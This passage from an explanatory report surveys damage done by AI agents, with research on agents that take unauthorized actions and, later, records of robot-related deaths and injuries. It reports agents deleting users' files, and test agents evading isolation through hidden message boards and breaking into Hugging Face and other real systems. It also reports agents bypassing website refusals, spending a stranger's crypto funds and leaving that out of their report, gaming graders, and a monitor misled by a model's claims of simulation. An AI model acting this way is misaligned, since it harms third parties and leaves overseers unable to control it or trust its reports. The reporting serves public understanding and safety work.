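A comparison with the file-damage study suggests how much reporting distorts the picture. In the logs, 11 of the 1,372 episodes with damage (0.8 percent) were hard to reverse. In the public reports of Zhong and colleagues, users could not fully recover the data in 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome. The definitions differ, and the public reports include leaked secrets, which nobody can take back. Still, the fifty-fold gap probably exists largely because people who have permanently lost something are much more likely to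 complain in public.

Tang and colleagues also found that developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Violated instructions and inaccurate progress reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems, but this may only mean that coding errors declined faster than these problems did.

### Agents that do more than a harmless request asks

Experiments avoid the reporting problem because the researchers see every run. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests and checked whether they took actions the user had not authorized. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds junk, project files and an old backup containing the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Sonnet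 4.6, deleted everything.

Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the share of runs with at least one unauthorized action ranged from 0.2 to 27.7 percent, depending on the product and the model inside it. The product mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorized actions in 27.7 percent of runs inside Claude Code, but in 1.1 percent inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that tended to ask before continuing. The researchers had turned off permission prompts, so the Claude Code figure does not apply to people who approve each action.

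The wording of the request also affected the rate. In 76 scenarios, the researchers compared requests that stated what the agent was allowed to do with requests that didn't. Omitting this information raised the rate from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and from 0 to 17.1 percent for another model, GLM-4.6. The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of scenarios that also varied in other ways. People seldom list everything an agent must leave alone, so tests that do may make agents look safer than they are.

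Such rates depend heavily on the test. In *SNARE*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found unauthorized actions in 19.5 percent of 10,000 runs. This time OpenHands was the worst of the four products, and its rate with Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8 percent, up from 1.1 percent in the earlier test. The new test steered towards the scenarios that most often caused overstepping and added text or files that encouraged it. It also counted any file that the agent added or removed without being asked, including changes that a user might have welcomed.

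Qu and colleagues report an elicitation rate, which is how often their method could bring out the behaviour, and warn that the rate would be lower in everyday use. Unauthorized actions also don't necessarily cause harm, and both tests counted even reading a file of passwords. When a person rechecked 50 runs from the first test, about a quarter of those the software had flagged were false alarms.

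### Why there is no failure rate per use

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of damaging events and a count of uses for the same set of agents. Public reports cover an unknown share of the damaging events. AI companies hold much of the usage data, but the published research does not pair their usage figures with a count of the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of its agents' actions appeared irreversible, but that figure does not measure how often agents cause damage, because many irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are exactly what the user wanted.

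Counts of damaging events can be too low or too high, so there is no simple way to correct them. A company that restores its database overnight often has no duty to tell anyone, and some people never notice the damage, whereas serious robot injuries tend to appear in workplace-safety records. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and point out that people seldom report safeguards that work. A famous incident can also inflate the count by encouraging people to blame agents for losses with other causes, as may have happened with the deleted Swedish television series. An increase in reports from one year to the next could reflect more failures, more agents or more press interest.

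An average failure rate per session would also apply to hardly anyone, because a session can be two short questions or a night of unattended work, and an agent with access to a test folder can do far less damage than one with access to production systems. A company could still measure its own rate if it logged every agent action and every restoration of lost data. If several companies did this with shared definitions, the results would be far more informative than another survey of executives.

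### What decides the cost

Few sources estimate the financial cost of these incidents, so Kumar and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Researchers have instead measured whether users could recover their data. In the file-damage reports with a known outcome, 31 percent of users recovered it easily, often with a single version-control command, and 29 percent recovered it with substantial effort. The remaining 40 percent permanently lost some or all of their data, typically personal files without a backup or work they had not yet saved to version control.

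Kaya and colleagues tested recovery directly. They registered seven hypotheses before collecting data, and three met the criteria they had set. In the first part of the study, which involved no AI, they used scripts to make 22 typical mistakes in four widely used database systems: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The mistakes included deleting a whole table and running a cleanup meant for staging against production.

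Without a backup, the mistakes that could be applied caused permanent loss in 68 of 80 cases. The four database systems differed on only one mistake, deleting a table. PostgreSQL and SQLite can undo the deletion if it is part of a transaction, a group of changes that the user can still cancel, while MySQL and MariaDB make it final immediately. With the minimum backup described in each system's documentation, no case caused permanent loss.

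That result holds whoever makes the mistake, but it is a best case. The researchers made the backup just before the mistake, so it included all recent work, unlike PocketOS's three-month-old copy. Restoring the data also did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created on MySQL and MariaDB.

The results on restricted access come from the second part of the study, which tested agents built on six small open-weight models in 9,468 trials on nine database systems. The researchers marked every fiftieth record as protected and, after trying the database's own recovery features, checked which protected records were still missing. The main comparison used four of the six models, with each system's default access and no extra backup.

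Permanent loss ranged from 0 of 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15 percent on MySQL and SQLite. Agents on Cassandra destroyed protected records in 62 of the 432 trials, but Cassandra by default saves a copy before anyone empties or deletes a table, and those copies restored everything. On ClickHouse, recovery features reduced the loss from 16 to 4 percent of trials. The researchers began recovery within seconds, however, and ClickHouse by default keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes, so a user who noticed the next morning would have been too late.

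The choice of model mattered about as much as the database. Across the four models, permanent loss ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 percent. Kaya and colleagues limit their claims to the small models they tested. They decline to rank the databases because some differences came from their own setup. For example, they had cleared MySQL's log of changes, which might otherwise have allowed more recovery.

The loss figures look worse than they are because in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. In most of these trials, the user had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy, so the agent did what it was told. Loss of original records ranged from 0 to 11 percent across databases and from 1.5 to 8.1 percent across models. Losing a backup does no immediate harm, but it can make a later mistake permanent.

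Zhong and colleagues built a similar safeguard for ordinary files. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and lets the agent see and undo what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes before they reached the real files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it.

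Backups and undo functions restore only what the owner controls, so they cannot make a leaked password secret again. In the coding logs, 5 of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes affected something outside the project, where the developer could not simply go back to an earlier version.

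## What has happened when agents acted on strangers' systems without permission?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane lost data to agents they had chosen to use, but Hugging Face had not chosen to use these agents and did not know for several days whose they were.

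The owners of these systems could not have approved the agent's commands or ignored its warnings, though they may have left weaknesses in their own defences. In most of these cases, an AI company was both developer and user because it was running its own model for training or testing. That means there was usually no careless customer to blame, as there can be when an agent deletes data. The same companies wrote most of the accounts of what happened, using records that few outsiders have seen.

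### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the damage came from agents built on an unreleased research model, and some from agents built on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It relied instead on isolation, setting the agents up to work without internet access or contact with one another.

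The isolation failed, and agents left messages for each other on an internal service that many of them could reach. Of the tasks they discussed on this improvised message board, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Some agents also got onto the internet and looked for the answers there. Their search led them to Hugging Face, which held a dataset related to the test.

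Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the number as 41, citing OpenAI's technical report. The agents gained full control of at least one server and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Days earlier, an agent had taken over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

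Most of the agents already had the correct flag, but they had read the test's published code and inferred that OpenAI would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so cheating by breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by "an autonomous AI agent system" built on a model the company could not identify. Staff first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Staff still reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They also rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that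 its users download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further. The company was still checking whether the agents had reached partners' or customers' data.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' traffic knocked the internal service offline, and security staff rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the message board. The people leading that response did not know what the board was or how much agents had used it. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

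On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its role in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). It locked away the research model, paused training of its newest models and brought in outside help with the investigation. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It had been using such monitors elsewhere in the company, but not on these tests.

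A related case became public only in September. OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, into another message board. Fortune (2026) reported that this lasted roughly two months, but the edits SiliconANGLE dates cover about four weeks, from 24 May to 22 June. A moderator noticed the messages in June and started deleting them, and the agents put up backup pages. Visitors who browsed as a person would first appeared from OpenAI's network on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day, which suggests that somebody at OpenAI knew by then.

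The harm was small, mainly a moderator's time, but OpenAI had not told the public. It said it had historically treated such behaviour as a matter for research publications. In the statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), it conceded that its disclosure practices had to expand and said it was still notifying parties its models had affected less seriously.

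### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.

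All four cases began with a search for a hidden flag in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. The agents therefore had no barrier to break through, and Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to note that, by Anthropic's account, they did not "escape".

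| Model | Harm to strangers | What the model did when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Identified the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and continued |
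| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded late in the run that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic judged the Opus 4.7 case the most serious because the agents had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its September assessment, it reported that they had also deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned. The security company in the Mythos 5 case was not a target. It routinely installs new packages from the public library of Python software to check them for malware, and one of its scanners ran this one. The library's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

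The July incidents dated back as far as April. Anthropic found them on 24 July and contacted the affected organizations three days later. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the incidents. The January intrusion was not discovered until August. Public reports alone might never have revealed these cases.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. It also agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

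Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out new rules for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Partners must check that an exercise is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as descriptions that may turn out to be false.

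On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, including its tools and test environment. An alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. By Anthropic's account, people had told Claude something false about its surroundings, and Claude then did the exercise as instructed.

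By the end of August, Anthropic no longer thought operational mistakes were the whole explanation. In September it withdrew much of the July account, conceding that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. It now named two faults in the models. "Biased reasoning" is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and "recklessness" is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

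The change is based largely on experiments with the record of the Mythos 5 run. Researchers restarted the model from chosen points, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. If the model had attacked because it honestly believed the systems were simulated, better evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

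In another experiment, separate copies of the model saw single results from the run without the preceding text. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 had been during the run to think the results came from a real system. At several points in the run, the model also responded to a sign that the system was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was.

In July, Anthropic presented the fact that the internal research model had stopped its attack as an encouraging sign. But in most similar reruns from the same record, the model continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck. The reruns were more favourable for Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A plain statement of which systems were off limits might well have prevented its intrusion.

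These findings are limited because Anthropic was studying its own models, its comparisons of their written reasoning with their internal activity gave only weak evidence, and it found no single cause in their training. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

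In the deletion cases, what an agent wrote before acting looked more reliable than a later apology, but these findings suggest that it can still be a poor guide to why the agent acts. One of Anthropic's newer automated monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 record, would have missed the incident because the model's repeated statements about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

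### Real websites and a false murder tip

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

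In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, so it probably did not divert any detectives. Fortune quoted the police calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Unlike the July intrusions, submitting the tip took no hacking skill, because a tip line is meant to accept messages from strangers.

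### OpenAI's data portals and the borrowed wallet

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began to publish reports of misaligned behaviour. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Nine days later it disclosed that agents had posted more than 50 ChatGPT users' images online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). These users had not chosen to use the agents that posted their images.

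*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page described 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four most recently disclosed all happened in June. OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September, and it rated two of the four as critical. The tasks described had nothing to do with hacking, which makes these cases harder to excuse than the one at Hugging Face.

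In one critical case, a government website, which OpenAI did not name, refused a request from an agent doing a research task. The agent got around the refusal and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was "ethical", but the agent continued. The AI model that graded the work did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct.

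In the other critical case, a model searching for public data got into live internal systems and changed them. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the two data cases as break-ins that took non-public records.

The wallet case did almost no financial harm. On 26 June an agent was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network, where developers try out software with tokens of little real-world value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the agent failed to get free tokens and spent a stranger's instead. The wallet's access details were publicly visible, and the agent described the funds in its reasoning as "effectively abandoned". *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says the agent then left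 the spending out of its report. OpenAI discovered it in September. The omission matters more than the money because anyone relying on the report would have had no reason to look for a victim.

*OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on four attempts by an OpenAI agent to get into data sites between late May and late June. Attempts on an American university's digital library, an American public repository of employment and education data, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare apparently failed. Officials at the Australian institute said that the agent had obtained no private information. The longest public complaint about delay came from Australia.

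The fourth attempt succeeded on 18 June, when an agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics service and reached aggregate figures on health spending and some non-public files. The authorities found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. They still opened a forensic investigation, which may well cost more than the data was worth, and criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to notify them.

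OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such work. Better grading may matter most for future models. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program fails to detect a cheat, it still rewards the model, which makes the same cheat more likely next time. But automated graders can also misbehave. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

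### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Many headlines used the word "rogue", including *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying that OpenAI had asked the agent to do something and it had done so by cheating. A TechRadar reporter later regretted using the word and wrote that the models "are doing exactly what they are designed to do".

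Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and not that the model had malicious goals of its own. In his view, a break-in at another company was clearly not an acceptable way for the model to finish its task. He and Woodward agree that the model had not rebelled, but differ over how much the assigned task explains its behaviour.

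The test conditions explain much of what happened at Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face Incident* lists three mitigating factors: a cybersecurity test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and it may have built the test environment badly. OpenAI's later measurements support this explanation. When it ran the test with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

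Agents with the same kind of assignment behaved differently, which suggests that the assignment alone did not determine what they did. Some saw the message board, described the activity as "clearly unethical" and declined to join in. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

Anthropic's July explanation was close to Woodward's position, but its September evidence counts against that position for Mythos 5. If the model had only been following instructions under a false belief, it should have behaved differently as that belief became harder to hold. Woodward's position explains Opus 4.7's behavior better. Nobody had told that model to stay away from the real company, and it often held back when it did receive such a hint. The position explains the October cases poorly, because a request for public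 statistics or an app update did not give the agent permission to enter any system.

The evidence therefore suggests that disregarding signs of harm is a fault in the model, at least for Mythos 5 and for the agents that wrote down an objection and then carried on. The companies are no less responsible, because training produces such faults. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models. OpenAI likewise found that elaborate cheating became more common and earned rewards during a training run that contributed to its research model.

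Nearly all these cases belong at the medium level of Carro and Lagnado's autonomy scale, since people had set the goal. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. A few of the Hugging Face agents came closer to the high level. They stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might be useful to the group, which some of them called a "swarm". One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. But the group had formed to pass OpenAI's test, so these agents had drifted from an assigned goal more than they had adopted a new one.

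## How do robots injure and kill people, and how much of that involves AI?

Robots have killed workers for almost half a century. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old employee at a Ford plant in Michigan, died on 25 January 1979 when a one-ton machine that fetched parts from storage struck him from behind. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* names him as the first human killed by a robot. Most of the US deaths that researchers have counted since 1992 happened while someone was maintaining a conventional robot, and AI seems to have played little part in them.

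### A fault, a person inside and a machine that can still move

Accounts differ on why Williams was in the machine's way. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), which dates the death to 26 January, he had gone into the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes that the inventory system had a fault and Ford had asked him to fetch parts by hand. In both accounts, a fault brought him into a space where machines were still running. Layne notes in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) that the robot kept working after it hit him and that nobody found his body for half an hour.

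Williams's family said that the robot had no safety mechanisms and made no warning noise. Litton, which had designed and built the storage system, alleged that Ford had let an untrained man into the area without a lockout, which means cutting a machine's power and securing the switch so that nobody can turn it on while someone is inside. A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, which settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), partly because workers' compensation law shields employers from sharing such costs. The court did not decide whether Ford had been careless, only whether Litton could claim from it.

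Industrial robots usually work in a robot cell, a fenced or guarded space that keeps people out of reach during normal production. When a part jams or a sensor needs cleaning, someone has to go in. If the robot still has power, it can hit them at once, as seems to have happened to Williams. A robot that looks switched off may be waiting for a signal. Layne describes one death in which a light sensor tripped unintentionally and a robotic platform struck the worker. In another, an injection moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools.

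A restart also killed a man at a plant in Goseong, South Korea, run by an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) summarises Ottogi's official filing on the accident. On 21 September 2026, two workers entered the area around a palletizer, a robot arm that stacks goods on pallets, to check a fault. One came out, assumed the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The arm started moving and pinned the second man, a contractor's employee in his forties, against a pallet. He died in hospital four days later.

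설 (2026) gives a slightly different account in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, in which staff stopped the machine, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave, but did not notice that the man was still inside, tidying products on the pallet. 최 (2026) reported in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* that the labour ministry found nobody had applied the lockout required for such work. The dead man normally drove a forklift, and at the end of September investigators were still trying to establish why he had been sent to check a robot.

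### Fences, interlocks and locks

A fence keeps people away from a robot while it works. An interlock cuts the robot's power when someone opens the gate in the fence, but it doesn't protect people who get past the fence another way.

In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the power. He then accidentally activated the robot he was trying to fix. According to Posch, his colleagues could not help him because they did not know that opening the fence would turn the robot off. In 1984 an American operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of a robot crushed him. He had taken a week's robotics course three weeks earlier but apparently thought that end was safe.

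Posch attributes such deaths largely to people's habit of bypassing safety devices. The layout of the work probably matters too, because workers have a reason to climb over the rail if picking up scrap means stopping production.

Lockout prevents somebody outside from closing the gate and restarting the robot while people are inside, which an interlock may not. Usually, everyone who goes in puts their own padlock on the power switch and keeps the key, so the machine cannot start until the last person has come out. At the Ottogi plant, this would have made the co-worker's wrong assumption harmless. Lockout works whether a fixed program or an AI model controls the robot, because neither can move an arm without power. Restricted permissions protect a database from a coding agent in much the same way.

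The first robot safety standards came in the years just after these early deaths. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, investigated the 1984 case and published advice on preventing robot injuries that December. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) date the main American standard to 1982, but the president of the trade association behind it told Business Insurance that the association developed it in 1986. Work on the standard may have begun in 1982 and finished in 1986.

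A 1999 edition added a structured method for assessing hazards, and a 2012 edition aligned the American rules with the international standard, ISO 10218. That standard, last updated in 2025, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that build robots into complete systems. Both parts are needed because fences are added only when a robot arm is installed. The industry association's president said that industrial robots had been safe partly because employers followed these voluntary standards. He had an interest in saying so, but the safeguards closely match the ways people had died.

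### How many people robots hurt

The federal census of workplace deaths had no separate code for robots. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, instead searched its short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read the results to confirm that a robot had been involved.

Layne found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. At least 24 happened during maintenance. According to the descriptions, 32 involved a robot striking or touching the person while moving under its own power. Layne believes he missed some deaths because his list of keywords was limited and some descriptions contained little detail.

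Deaths hardly changed over the period, with seven to nine in each block of five or six years. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to about 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed even part of that trend, the risk per robot fell considerably.

NIOSH (2017) had earlier announced a higher count, 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, when it opened a research centre for workplace robots. ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) reported that the 61 came from the same census that Layne used. Layne's count covers two more years of those records yet is lower, so the difference must come largely from what the researchers counted as a robot death.

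The announcement gave no method, and Layne's paper does not explain the gap. His manual check is a likely reason, since it excluded cases such as those where the description mentioned a robot only as part of the dead person's regular job. Such checks matter because a search for "robot" in *Accident Search Results*, a list from the federal workplace safety regulator OSHA, returns an employee who died of natural causes. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* now gives 41, which is the better figure because Layne published his method.

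Non-fatal injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), by Sanders and colleagues, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's severe injury reports. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mostly fractured legs and feet.

Suresh and colleagues also studied less serious harm. They searched Ohio's state-run workers' compensation system, which insures about two-thirds of the state's workers, and found 2,399 possible robot claims from 2001 to 2020. After three reviewers read each claim, 1,076 remained.

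| Records | Total | Stationary robot | Mobile robot | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| US severe accidents, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 | 0 |
| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 | 75 |

The Ohio claims cost $8.3 million in total, not adjusted for inflation. Most were minor. The median claim cost $532, and 85 percent involved at most a week away from work. Claims for six people whose injuries left them permanently unable to work accounted for almost half the total.

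Many of these "robot-related" claims had little to do with a robot's movements. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, such as those from lifting robot parts or loading a machine. Falls, slips and trips made up 11 percent of claims but nearly 30 percent of the cost, and five falls in the construction industry alone cost about $1.3 million. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

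Ohio's annual claims fell by about half over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped. This is plausible, but the falling count alone isn't enough to separate the standards' effect from that of other changes in Ohio's factories. They also found 98 claims by temporary agency workers placed in manufacturing, and warn that such workers often lack training and don't know the workplace well. The man who died at the Ottogi plant was in a similar position, as a contractor's employee doing work outside his regular job.

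South Korea has recorded more robot accidents than the American severe-injury reports contain, though the definitions probably differ. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* lists 369 robot accidents that injured operators there between 2009 and 2019, or 27 to 49 a year. All but 14 happened in manufacturing.

### How much of this involves AI?

Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded whether the robots used AI. Layne judged from the descriptions that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. These robots generally repeat movements that a person programmed, which puts them at the lowest level of autonomy. AI was therefore probably involved in only a small share of the recorded deaths, though nobody has measured it.

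The labels in these studies can suggest more autonomy than the machines had. Suresh and colleagues classed 34 claims as involving "autonomous" or "automatic" robots. In one of these, an automated guided vehicle ran over an employee's hand as he reached underneath it for a safety switch. Other machines called robots have a person steering them. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes two workers injured by remote-controlled demolition robots. One bumped his controller against the machine, which then pinned him to a wall.

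Schoonover and colleagues also describe a death in which the machine came closer to acting on its own. In 2015 a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstacle. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator tried to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably crouching under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work, and the forks came down on him.

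This death also involved a fault, a person near the machine and a restart, but there was no fence and nobody pressed a button. The forklift was built to resume when its path was clear, and he was in its blind spot. Killing him did not require a learned model.

When robots share space with people, sensors and limits on speed or force have to provide much of the protection that a fence would. Sanders and colleagues call for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, since robots often injure fingers, legs and feet. Suresh and colleagues classed 76 percent of the Ohio claims as "collaborative", meaning a person was working with the robot on a task such as assembly, handling materials or welding. The label describes the task, so it does not show that most of the injuries came from the newer arms designed to work beside people.

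An engineer can run a fixed program repeatedly and mark out everywhere the robot's arm will go. If a learned model instead generates the movements from camera input, an unfamiliar object or poor lighting could cause a movement that nobody saw in testing. Layne writes that avoiding collisions depends partly on people being able to predict the robot's motion, and this is harder when the motion is not fixed in advance.

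Replacing a robot's program with an AI model makes little difference to the safety of someone outside a sound fence, or inside the robot's cell with the power locked off. It matters most where the model's ability to recognize people is their main protection. A separate system that stops the robot when anyone comes too close would reduce this reliance on the model.

AI could also prevent injuries. Suresh and colleagues point to computer vision that identifies hazards and to mobile robots that warn people as they approach. Layne thinks robots need better sensors and AI to recognise objects in bad weather or low light. Existing injury counts are not enough to determine whether learned control makes robots more dangerous overall.

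Those counts also end too early to include any injuries caused by humanoid robots in 2025 or 2026; the American ones stop in 2017, 2020 and 2022. The agency that runs the census of deaths has considered adding a code for robots, which would make the next count easier. To measure AI's role, investigators would also have to record whether a program or a learned model produced the robot's movement.

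### Headlines that gave the robot a decision

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, the same South Korean county as the Ottogi plant. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. The robot, which stacked boxes of peppers on pallets, seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

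The Korea Times (2023) repeated a report from the news agency Yonhap, citing police, that the robot "appears to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box". Two British newspapers left out the "appears". The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) stated in its headline that the robot "mistook him for a box of vegetables", and The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* used the phrase "confusing him", also without qualification.

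The head of investigations at the local police station said that "it wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot", only a machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*. The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reported that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine, but police were still investigating whether the robot was defective or badly designed. Any human error could have been the dead man's or that of somebody else who had left the robot able to move.

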